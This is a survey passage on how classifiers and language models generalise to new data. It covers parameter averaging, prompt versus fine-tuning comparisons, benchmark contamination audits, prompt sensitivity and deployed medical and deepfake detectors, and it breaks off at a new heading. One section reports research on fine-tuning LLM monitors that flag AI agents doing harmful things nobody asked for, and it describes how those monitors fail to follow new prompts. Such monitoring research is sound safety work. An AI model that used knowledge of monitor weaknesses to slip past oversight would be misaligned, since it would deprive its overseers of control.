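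### Averaging the parameters

In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) compared zero-shot and fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an image model that can classify images from verbal descriptions of the classes. The two versions had the same size and pre-training. The team fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested both versions on five related datasets, including images of sketches, of sculptures and paintings, and of familiar objects in unusual settings.

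| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | Mean of five new datasets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% | 3.2 |
| Only the output layer trained | 85.2% | 72.6% | 12.6 |
| All parameters fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% | 17.6 |
| Average of zero-shot and fine-tuned | 86.8% | 76.9% | 9.9 |

Fine-tuning all the parameters gained 9.6 points on ImageNet but lost 4.8 points on the new datasets. Neither size nor pre-training can explain that loss, so in this case changing the parameters caused it. Training only the output layer gained nearly as much on ImageNet and lost less than a point on the new datasets. The rebuilt ImageNet test set was an exception, as in the study by Kumar and colleagues. The fine-tuned version scored 76.8% on it, and the zero-shot version scored 70.5%.

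The last row of the table shows the remedy that Wortsman and colleagues propose. If θ₀ stands for the parameters of the zero-shot model and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned one, the new model has the parameters

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a parameter that was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after it becomes 0.4. The averaged model runs as fast as either original and needs no further training. It scored 8.3 points higher than the fine-tuned model on the new datasets and 0.6 higher on ImageNet. Choosing the best α with the help of the test labels would have raised its score on the new datasets only from 76.9% to 77.4%, so the result hardly depends on a lucky choice of α.

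The averaged model also beat the zero-shot model on the new datasets, by 3.5 points, even though its gap was three times as large.

It is not fully clear why averaging works. Averaging two networks that started from different random values usually gives a useless network, but here fine-tuning started from θ₀ itself. If fine-tuning changes only the output layer, averaging the parameters is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The zero-shot model was more confident on most of the new datasets and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so each tended to determine the answer where it was the better model. The researchers leave open why averaging works for whole networks.

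Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Two learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters, gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other but differed by as much as 8 points on the new datasets, so a developer could not have used ImageNet accuracy to choose the better one. These experiments all used images, and Wortsman and colleagues left language for later work.

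### The same facts in the prompt or in training

A more recent experiment with text used the same model and the same information in both conditions. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Because the facts were invented, they could not have been in the model's pre-training data.

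One set described fictional celebrities. For some of them, the training text always gave the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington" followed by the film she had directed. The test gave the description and asked the model to choose the right name from four. With the facts in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning on them, its accuracy was close to zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It always chose names that had come after a description in its training text, a kind of shortcut, since training had rewarded it for producing those names in that position.

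The advantage of the prompt was large for drawing conclusions from pairs of statements and smaller for reversing comparisons between nonsense words. The researchers also built a set of connected facts about 110 categories, based on real animals and objects but with invented names. On this dataset, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because related facts supported the same conclusion. When the training text gave only one fact about a category, putting the text in the prompt helped very little.

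Lampinen and colleagues then had a language model write out reversals and other consequences of the training text, and added these to the fine-tuning data. With these additions, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the prompted one, and often better. Changing the parameters was therefore not harmful in itself. Much of the loss came from conclusions the training text left implicit, which the model could draw when the text was in its prompt but not after fine-tuning on it.

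The experiment used only one model and tested factual knowledge, not classification. It offers a reason fine-tuning can generalise narrowly, but doesn't show how much of the score gap between two fake-news datasets that reason explains.

### Fine-tuning a model that still reads a prompt

A fine-tuned language model can still receive written instructions, so a developer might hope to combine the accuracy of training with the flexibility of a prompt. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters on classification tasks. Each task had its own prompt stating the criteria, and the model had to answer "1" or "0". Each run used one task or a mix of two. The tasks included spotting requests for help with cyberattacks, spotting requests about chemical weapons, judging the sentiment of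 film reviews, and spotting AI agents that do something harmful nobody asked for.

Training on cyberattack requests, without any agent records, gave 75% of the improvement on the AI agent task that came from training on agent records directly. Training on less similar tasks helped less. The test used agent environments that were missing from all the training data, so even the model trained on agent records had to generalise. Martin and Roger chose the learning rate by its results on agent test data, so the scores may be slightly too high.

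Adding cyberattack examples also helped when the training data already included agent records, even when the cyberattack examples outnumbered the agent records 14 to 1. Rewording the prompt or asking for "yes" and "no" instead of "1" and "0" did not change the results. The training also helped when the model reasoned at length before answering, although the training had not included such reasoning. Training on cyberattack requests alone raised the 8-billion-parameter model's AUC in this mode from 0.84 to 0.94.

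But the fine-tuned models did not always follow a new prompt. Martin and Roger describe two kinds of failure. In "overflowing", a model trained to flag cyberattacks also flagged chemical harms and misinformation, even though the prompt asked only about cyberattacks. In "sticking", the model received the same kind of conversations as in training but a different question, such as whether the user was French. It still answered "yes" for the harmful conversations, although it had answered the new question correctly before fine-tuning.

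Sticking to the labelling rule learned in training matters when two datasets contain similar items but label them differently. A model trained on thousands of satirical articles labelled "fake" may ignore a prompt that defines satire as real news. An ordinary benchmark may not reveal the problem. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.854 on a general test of instruction following before training on cyberattack requests and 0.856 afterwards.

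Further training on general instructions largely repaired both failures but slightly reduced performance on the original classification task. In one experiment, Martin and Roger had 3,000 classification examples and 200,000 general instructions with answers. Each classification example contributes one token (a word or part of a word) to the training error, while the other answers average about 4,000 tokens. When the two sets were shuffled together, classification supplied only 3,000 of about 800 million tokens, and most of the benefit of classification training disappeared. Training on all the classification examples first and the general instructions afterwards gave results similar to classification training alone at all three model sizes. Giving the classification examples 125 times as much weight also worked, at least for the smallest model.

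The answers in the general data came from the same Qwen3 model before its classification training. The second stage may therefore work partly by moving the model back towards its earlier behaviour, which averaging the parameters does more directly. Martin and Roger did not test this explanation.

### Essay scores on new questions

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can still produce a classifier that works on other data. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 that had been fine-tuned with LoRA on only 480 essays. The essays came from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and answered two questions. Gayed tested the model without further changes on 12,100 TOEFL essays that answered eight other questions.

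The model scored each essay in half-point steps, and Gayed converted the scores to the three levels in the public data, which are low, medium and high. The converted scores matched the human raters' levels for 77.8% of the essays, compared with 54.3% for always answering "medium". Only two essays were scored two levels away from the human rating. Gayed also reports quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and that penalises large errors more than small ones. It was 0.702 overall and between 0.677 and 0.730 on each of the eight questions. Agreement was no higher on questions whose subjects were close to those of the two training questions.

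An earlier test of the same kind of model on the two training questions gave a kappa of 0.828, but the difference between this and the later figure doesn't measure a generalisation gap, because the earlier test compared scores in half-point steps rather than three levels and its model had trained on only 120 essays. The change of data was also mild. The new essays came from the same test and genre and were scored with the same guide, so the labelling rule was almost the same.

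The model's results were steady across questions but differed between groups of writers. Among essays that the human raters had placed in the low level, the model agreed for 66.0% of those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but for only 48.3% of those by speakers of French, German, Italian and Spanish. It rated nearly all the rest medium. The European group also received scores about 0.3 points higher within the medium and high levels. The model may be biased, or the European essays may have been better within each level. The public data can't show which, because they don't include the raters' exact scores. The mix of languages in the 480 training essays does not seem to explain the difference. Chinese speakers had written more of those essays than any other group, but their new essays still received lower scores than average for their level.

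Gayed did not run the original Gemma model with only a prompt on the same essays. Without that comparison, the study can't show whether fine-tuning created the difference between groups or the model already had it. It also can't show how much of the stable performance across questions came from the 480 essays.

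## Prior exposure to test data and sensitivity to prompt wording

The language models in these comparisons may have been trained on the public test items or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination. Someone may also have used the test items to improve the prompt. In either case, a prompted model can get similarly high scores on every well-known dataset and still do worse on a new one.

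### Tests for exposure

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen test items is to search its training data for them, but the developers of leading models don't publish that data. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) searched training data where they could and also used three indirect tests. They asked models to produce examples of a task, checked whether generated answers matched a dataset word for word, and compared scores on datasets released before and after each model's training cut-off, the date when its developers stopped collecting text.

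Finding a test item in the training data is strong evidence of exposure, but failing to find it proves little, because the item may be there in another format. Comparing scores on older and newer datasets should catch most exposure that raises scores, but it can also suggest exposure where there was none, because newer datasets may be harder or cover different subjects. In classification, even if a model can recall an article word for word, the article may have appeared many times in its training data without the label that the dataset's makers gave it.

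*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) measured how often recall tests miss exposure, using 11 open models with known training data. One test gives a model the first 50 tokens of a document and checks how much of the next 50 it reproduces. The test separated datasets in the training data from newer ones with an average AUC of 0.73, but did barely better than chance for two of the models.

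Their own test reached 0.95. It has the model predict a word twice, once with other documents from the same dataset in the prompt and once without. The extra documents usually help with unfamiliar text but interfere with memorised text. For one patent from the training data, they corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, while for a newer patent they corrected 10 and spoiled 1. However, the extra documents can only spoil a prediction that was right without them, so text that is merely easy to predict may look memorised. The unseen datasets were also all newer, and their later date may explain part of the separation.

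### Classification by older language models

Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, released between 2020 and early 2023, on 16 classification datasets. They counted how often a model beat the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. Models beat this baseline significantly more often on datasets released before their training data cut-off. The newer datasets don't seem to have been harder, since the accuracy of fine-tuned models was unrelated to a dataset's year of release.

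Their most striking result covers 51 pairs of a model and a dataset. In each pair, the dataset came out after the model's training cut-off, and the model produced no example of the task when asked. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one pair. Taken at face value, this means that prompted models of that time could hardly do any classification task they hadn't been trained on.

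That conclusion is too strong. Li and Flanigan left out five of the 56 pairs with newer datasets, and all five seem to involve later versions of GPT-3, which were among the strongest models in the study. A model that is good at a task can write an example of it without having seen the dataset, so leaving out these pairs may remove capable models along with contaminated ones. Several of the remaining models had not been trained to follow instructions, which put them at a disadvantage on any prompted task.

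The search of training data gave mixed results too. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, had eight examples of the SST-2 sentiment task in its fine-tuning data and scored 14.6 points higher than LLaMA on that task. But it also scored 24.2 points higher on CREPE, for which the search found no examples.

### Rebuilt arithmetic problems

Rebuilding a test set, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet, gives a more controlled comparison if the new items are as hard as the old ones. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a public benchmark, and kept them private. Other people who tried to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People also solved slightly more new problems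 than old ones in 15 minutes (4.4 compared with 4.1), so the new set doesn't seem harder.

The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

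Models that were more likely to generate the old test questions tended to lose more accuracy on the new ones, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems, or chosen which version of a model to release by its benchmark score. The result is reassuring about strong models, but less so for classification, because a model that can solve an unseen arithmetic problem still can't work out whether a dataset's makers counted satire as fake.

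### Recent audits

A more recent audit found clear signs of memorisation in leading models. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues from public Python projects, and a model must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

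Exposure especially helps on this benchmark because many of its tests are faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test requires a function name that the task description never mentions. A model trained on the project's later code may produce the name, but a good programmer who hasn't seen that code would have to guess it.

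GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If prior exposure explains all 31, it added about 6 points to the model's score on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, but OpenAI did not estimate the total effect. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark as flawed. OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro instead, but in July 2026 it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken.

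Models can also benefit from reworded versions of test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's published training data for what they call semantic duplicates, training items that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model enough to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. No standard method for filtering out test items removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

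Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and then testing it on both halves.

| Benchmark | Training items | Gain on the duplicated half (points) | Gain on the other half (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | Exact or semantic duplicates | about 20 | about 20 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Exact duplicates | 11.5 | 6.5 |
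| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 17 | 9 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 2 | 7 |

The gains extended to items with no duplicate in the training data, but mostly not to related benchmarks. The related benchmarks were imperfect, and Olmo 3 already scored near chance on the one for MuSR. Fine-tuning on text that resembled MuSR's items but didn't duplicate them hardly changed the score, so the model must have learned something particular to MuSR. Even when duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the estimated natural rate, accuracy on other MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 points. However, the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so this result shows the effect such exposure can have, but not that it had happened.

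Prior exposure to a dataset weakens the distinction between trained and prompted models. A zero-shot model has not been trained for the task on a particular dataset, but if its training data included hundreds of items from a public dataset, its score on that dataset is closer to an in-dataset score, even if the test items were new to it.

There is less evidence on how common the problem is in closed models. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy (2026) used text matching to flag 13.8% of 513 questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and estimated that exposure added 3 to 5 points to scores, depending on the subject. The developers of the six models in the audit don't publish their training data, so a match shows only that a model could have seen the question.

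### Memorised answers and familiar subjects

Being familiar with a kind of data is different from having memorised the test answers. A model that has read many product reviews should be good at judging new ones, and this is a legitimate advantage. Researchers can measure how much of a score depends on near-copies of the test items by retraining the model without them. This is usually too expensive with language models, but researchers have done it with the image model CLIP.

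CLIP classifies sketches and other unusual pictures much more accurately than ImageNet-trained models that match its accuracy on ImageNet. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributed this advantage to which images the training set contains, and ruled out the size of the training set, the use of captions and the training objective as main causes. This finding left open whether CLIP had learned more general features or had just been trained on pictures very similar to the test images.

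In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that about 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches, had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified about 69% of the sketches with a near-duplicate and 35% of those without any close match.

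The researchers then removed the 8.3 million training images, out of 201 million, that were more similar to a test sketch than anything in ImageNet's training set was. After retraining, accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to score about 14%. The very similar images therefore explain about 5 points of a 36-point advantage.

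But the remaining training data still contained many sketches that were not close matches to the test ones. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes a stricter experiment, in which CLIP was trained only on natural images, without sketches, paintings or other renditions. This model did much worse on renditions than a CLIP model trained on the same number of images of both kinds. CLIP's advantage on sketches seems to depend on training on sketches, but not on near-copies of the test images. The advantage should carry over to another collection of sketches, but there is less reason to expect it on a type of image that is rare on the web.

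A language model's training data may include reports of how a news story turned out. One of the fake-news datasets concerns the Notre-Dame fire of 2019, and a model released in 2025 was probably trained on later reports about the cause. Those reports could help it classify rumours about that fire even if it never saw the dataset's labels, but they wouldn't help with rumours about new events. Removing copies of the dataset from the training data would leave the reports in place, so only a test on events after the training cut-off can show how well the model does without hindsight.

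### Changes in format and wording

A prompted model's score can also depend on features of the prompt unrelated to the task. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, a test that changes only formatting details, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and measures how much the scores vary. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this and later work. In one study of 20 models and 39 tasks, paraphrasing the instructions changed which models ranked highest. In another, the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat (2023) gave scores 45 points apart.

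Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the variation across prompts comes from how researchers score the answers. For multiple-choice questions, a common method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options rather than using its written answer. Those probabilities can shift with the format even when the model would write the same answer. Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompts on six benchmarks and had another language model judge the written answers instead.

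On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts under the probability method. The standard deviation was 28 points with that method and 0.5 points with the judge. The ranking of four open models also changed little between prompts with the judge, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.30 under the probability method. Human annotators largely agreed with the judge.

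However, an average score can stay stable while individual answers change. The human annotators gave the answers from all 12 prompts the same grade, right or wrong, on only 73% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 52%. These changes largely cancel out in a benchmark score, but they can still affect a person whose post a moderator removes under one prompt wording and would have kept under another.

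Newer and larger models seem less sensitive to wording. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that larger models and models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive, and that adding a single example to the prompt reduced sensitivity substantially. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with no special prompt, with an expert role, or with a fixed answer format. No model's accuracy differed significantly between the three conditions, and for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, every difference was reliably within 2 points. But leading models answered 97% to 99% of the questions correctly, which leaves little room for a prompt to matter, and the small models' scores varied too much to establish that the prompts were equivalent.

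These tests mostly reword the same question. Rewording a classification prompt may also change which items count as positive, as in Fomin's tests, where the detection rate of a language model used as a judge ranged from 11% to 93%. Better scoring of answers and larger models won't remove this sensitivity, because a model that follows instructions should respond to a change in the rule.

### The best of ten equally good prompts

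Choosing the prompt with the best score on labelled items is a form of fitting, because the labels then influence how the model classifies. On average, the best score also overstates the chosen prompt's performance, even if all the prompts are equally good.

Suppose a developer tries ten prompts, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on the same 100 items. Each score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. If the prompts make unrelated mistakes, the highest of the ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true accuracy. The developer would report about 86% for a prompt that is right 80% of the time.

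In practice, the bias is smaller because different prompts tend to fail on the same items. In the human check by Hua and colleagues, agreement between prompts on which answers were right ranged from 0.67 to 0.79, on a scale much like a correlation. With a correlation of 0.75, the part of the luck that differs between prompts has a standard deviation of only 2 points, and the best prompt scores about 83%.

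| Average reported accuracy (true accuracy 80%) | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Best of ten prompts, unrelated mistakes | 86% | 82% |
| Best of ten prompts, correlation of 0.75 | 83% | 81% |
| The chosen prompt on a fresh sample | 80% | 80% |

A fresh sample removes the bias because luck that raised a prompt's score on the original items does not affect its score on the new ones. A prompt that really is better will tend to score higher on the fresh sample too. The sample stops being fresh once the developer sees the result and tries more prompts.

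Testing a prompt on new items from the dataset used to choose it still doesn't measure performance on other datasets. A prompt that classes satire as fake may score highest on one dataset because it matches that dataset's labelling rule, and it will score highest again on new items from the same dataset. To estimate performance on other datasets, the developer has to choose the prompt without using the test dataset.

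### Which results survive

Prior exposure to test data can't easily explain why CLIP did worse on new datasets after Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned it, because both versions of the model had the same pre-training. Nor can it easily explain the advantage of prompting in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, which used invented facts. It probably doesn't explain why GPT-5's drop between English and South Slavic speeches in topic classification was small either, since those test sets were private.

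Qwen's lead over DeBERTa on unfamiliar fake-news datasets is less certain. Qwen can't have memorised the labels of all ten datasets, because it did poorly on the political statements and on the satire in FakeVsSatire. But much of its lead came from two datasets, one of them about the Notre-Dame fire, where hindsight may have helped it.

A convincing test would use items that had never been public or that concern events after the model's training cut-off, and the researchers would fix the prompts before seeing any labels. It would help to collect the new items by the same procedure as an older public dataset, and to run a classifier trained on neither set. Suppose the prompted model falls from 84% on the old items to 76% on the new ones, while the classifier falls from 70% to 67%. If the new items are harder and this affects both systems equally, difficulty explains 3 points of the prompted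 model's 8-point drop, and exposure or hindsight may explain the other 5.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) meets part of this standard. It compares twenty models on questions about annual reports. The questions come from a dataset that its maker kept off the public web until release, and the paper checks for remaining exposure by comparing models with different training cut-offs. Even private data can leak through testing, because researchers have to send the items to the companies that run closed models. Li and Flanigan suspect this happened with FOMC, a dataset of statements about monetary policy. Its makers tested GPT-3 models on it before releasing it, and later versions of GPT-3 did notably well.

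## Performance after deployment

The items in a test set are complete and already labelled, even when the set is private and newly collected. In a hospital or on a website, some inputs are missing, people act on the classifier's output, and the right answer may come late or never. Running a finished classifier on records from a real site shows how well it performs on new data, but the other problems mostly become visible only when people use it.

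### Radiology algorithms at other hospitals

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies of neural networks that make diagnoses from medical images. Each study gave a score on the developers' own data and one on outside data. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) scored lower on the outside data, whereas chance alone would lower the scores of about half. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and 42 algorithms (49%) lost at least 0.05, including 21 (24%) that lost at least 0.10. None of the study characteristics that the reviewers examined was associated with the size of the change, so a hospital can't use them to predict which algorithm will perform well on new data.

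These losses are mostly much smaller than those of the fake-news classifiers. One plausible reason is that hospitals agree more closely on what counts as a fracture than dataset makers do on what counts as fake news. Publication bias may also have distorted the figures, according to a summary of the review by Yu and colleagues. It could make the losses look too small, because developers have little reason to publish failures of their own products, or too large, because outside researchers may find a striking failure easier to publish than an unremarkable success.

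Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found only six studies from 2022 to 2025 that met their criteria. The median drop in AUC was about 0.03, but a small median drop doesn't guarantee that every algorithm will work as well on new patients. When one detector of neck fractures was used on older trauma patients, its sensitivity (another name for recall) stayed about the same, at 86% compared with 85%, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. Among 1,000 patients without a fracture, that would mean 300 false alarms instead of 60. In all six studies, researchers ran the algorithms on stored scans, so the results don't show how doctors would have responded to those alarms.

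### Deepfakes that people had flagged

Deepfakes are images, recordings or videos generated or altered with AI. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible deepfakes in 2024. The material came from social media and from TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used first by journalists and later by the general public. It covers 88 websites and 52 languages.

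The researchers tested three open-source detectors for each medium and compared their scores with those on the datasets used in the original publications. They then fine-tuned each detector on 60% of the new material and tested it on the rest. They also tested 22 commercial detectors, whose makers had not seen the test data. The table gives the AUC.

| Medium | Original test data (mean) | New material (mean) | Best fine-tuned detector | Best commercial detector |
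|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their published scores give a drop of about 41% for video. Even when calculated correctly, these percentages understate the loss, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 rather than 0. The average video detector lost nearly nine-tenths of its advantage over guessing.

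Some of the loss came from newer ways of making deepfakes. Two of the video detectors were on average 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, the kind of generator behind OpenAI's Sora. After fine-tuning on material that included such videos, the difference shrank to about 5%. Even after fine-tuning, videos in which only some of the faces were fake remained about 17% harder for the detectors, probably because their designers had assumed that a video is either entirely real or entirely fake. Background music, which people who make deepfakes often add, lowered the accuracy of fine-tuned audio detectors by 18%.

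The new material was also unusually hard, since people tend to ask a checking service about items they can't judge themselves. The scores are therefore a better guide to how the detectors would do in such a service than to how they would do on everything posted to a social network. Some detectors couldn't process every file, for example because a recording was too long or a face appeared in too few frames. The researchers left those files out of the detector's score, which makes the score too high even as a guide to the service, because a user who had uploaded one of them would have received no answer.

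The commercial audio score may also be too high. When no source could settle whether a recording was fake, the labellers called it fake only if they heard signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake. This rule hid some of the detectors' mistakes, because fakes that the detectors missed were not labelled fake.

### A sepsis model at one hospital system

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. In 2018, the American software company Epic Systems released a logistic regression model that estimates each hospital patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The model's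 AUC there was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong and colleagues found that the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) at an alert threshold in the range that Epic recommended. It caught 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, so about 12% of its flags were right. All but 183 of these 843 patients had already received timely antibiotics, so the model flagged 38 stays for each sepsis patient it caught who had not. The 183 patients were 7% of all the sepsis cases, which MedCity News (2021) misreported as 7% of the cases that clinicians missed.

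Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The objection to the threshold is fair with regard to false alarms, which a higher threshold would have reduced. But the model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and a higher threshold would have made it miss more. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on it.

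A difference in labelling better explains at least part of the drop. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and discarded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh adds that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. The drop from about 0.8 to 0.63 therefore combines the effects of a new hospital, a new labelling rule and a stricter rule about which scores count.

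The model's performance also depends on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of this first version. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom describes an analysis of more than 800,000 patient encounters in which the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

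### Inputs that reveal what doctors suspect

The stricter timing rule matters because the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, which raises the patient's score. When the diagnosis is later confirmed in the record, the model looks accurate, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

A later evaluation used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or medical tests, when a warning would still have been useful. The model did no better than a coin toss on those data, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. An ordinary test at a second hospital would probably not have revealed the problem, since doctors there also order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis.

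This evaluation is demanding because any model has little information about a patient who has had no tests. Still, a hospital that buys an early warning system needs it to detect problems before its staff do.

### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it is trained on each hospital's own records and uses Sepsis-3, an international definition based on signs of infection and organ damage. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, starting when each system began using it. They labelled cases by Sepsis-3 too, so their test avoided the conflict over definitions that affected the 2021 test.

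The threshold in the table is the score at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. The last column gives the share of sepsis cases that the researchers excluded because the patient developed sepsis within an hour and had no blood count yet.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Precision | Cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
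| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites, which predicted the average AUC fairly well but not how much it varied. The new version scored higher than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, though the Sepsis-3 labels probably put it at a disadvantage.

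Wong and colleagues suggest that the new version did better at sites where more patients already had sepsis when they arrived, because sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict. The differences between sites may therefore come largely from their patients. Wong and colleagues can't tell how well the model would work without local training, because all four sites first trained it on their own records. Its scores are closer to in-dataset scores from a later period than to cross-dataset scores.

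Thresholds transferred much less well than rankings. Catching 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan required a threshold of 14, so MetroHealth's threshold of 35 would have caught fewer. Precision also depends on what counts as a prediction. The table counts each encounter once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Only 3% to 5% of individual high scores were followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

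The last column covers patients who developed sepsis before they had a usable score. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, because such scores are unreliable. If we count these patients as missed, the share of cases caught at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%, and at Emory to about 54%. Sites differ in how fast they can draw and analyse blood, so the model's usefulness depends partly on the laboratory, which a dataset of complete records would not show.

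### Alerts that change the labels

A deployed classifier can also affect the data later used to judge it. Under Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff order both a culture (a test for microbes) and antibiotics. An alert may prompt staff to order both.

Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 130 would have met the definition of sepsis without the alerts. Its precision is 13%. If the alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 50 of the others, and these patients also have signs of organ damage, 180 flags will count as correct. Measured precision rises to 18%, although the model hasn't become any better at recognising sepsis.

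The records can also understate a model's accuracy. If a patient has sepsis and nobody treats it, the records count the patient as negative, and a correct alert counts as a false alarm. An alert would have been most valuable in these cases, so the model's benefit is hard to measure when they are missing from the recorded positives.

Wong and colleagues considered the first problem and found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced. This is reassuring, but all four sites had previously used alerts from the old version, so the earlier rate may already have included their effect. Running both versions without issuing alerts would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

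### Eye photographs taken in clinics

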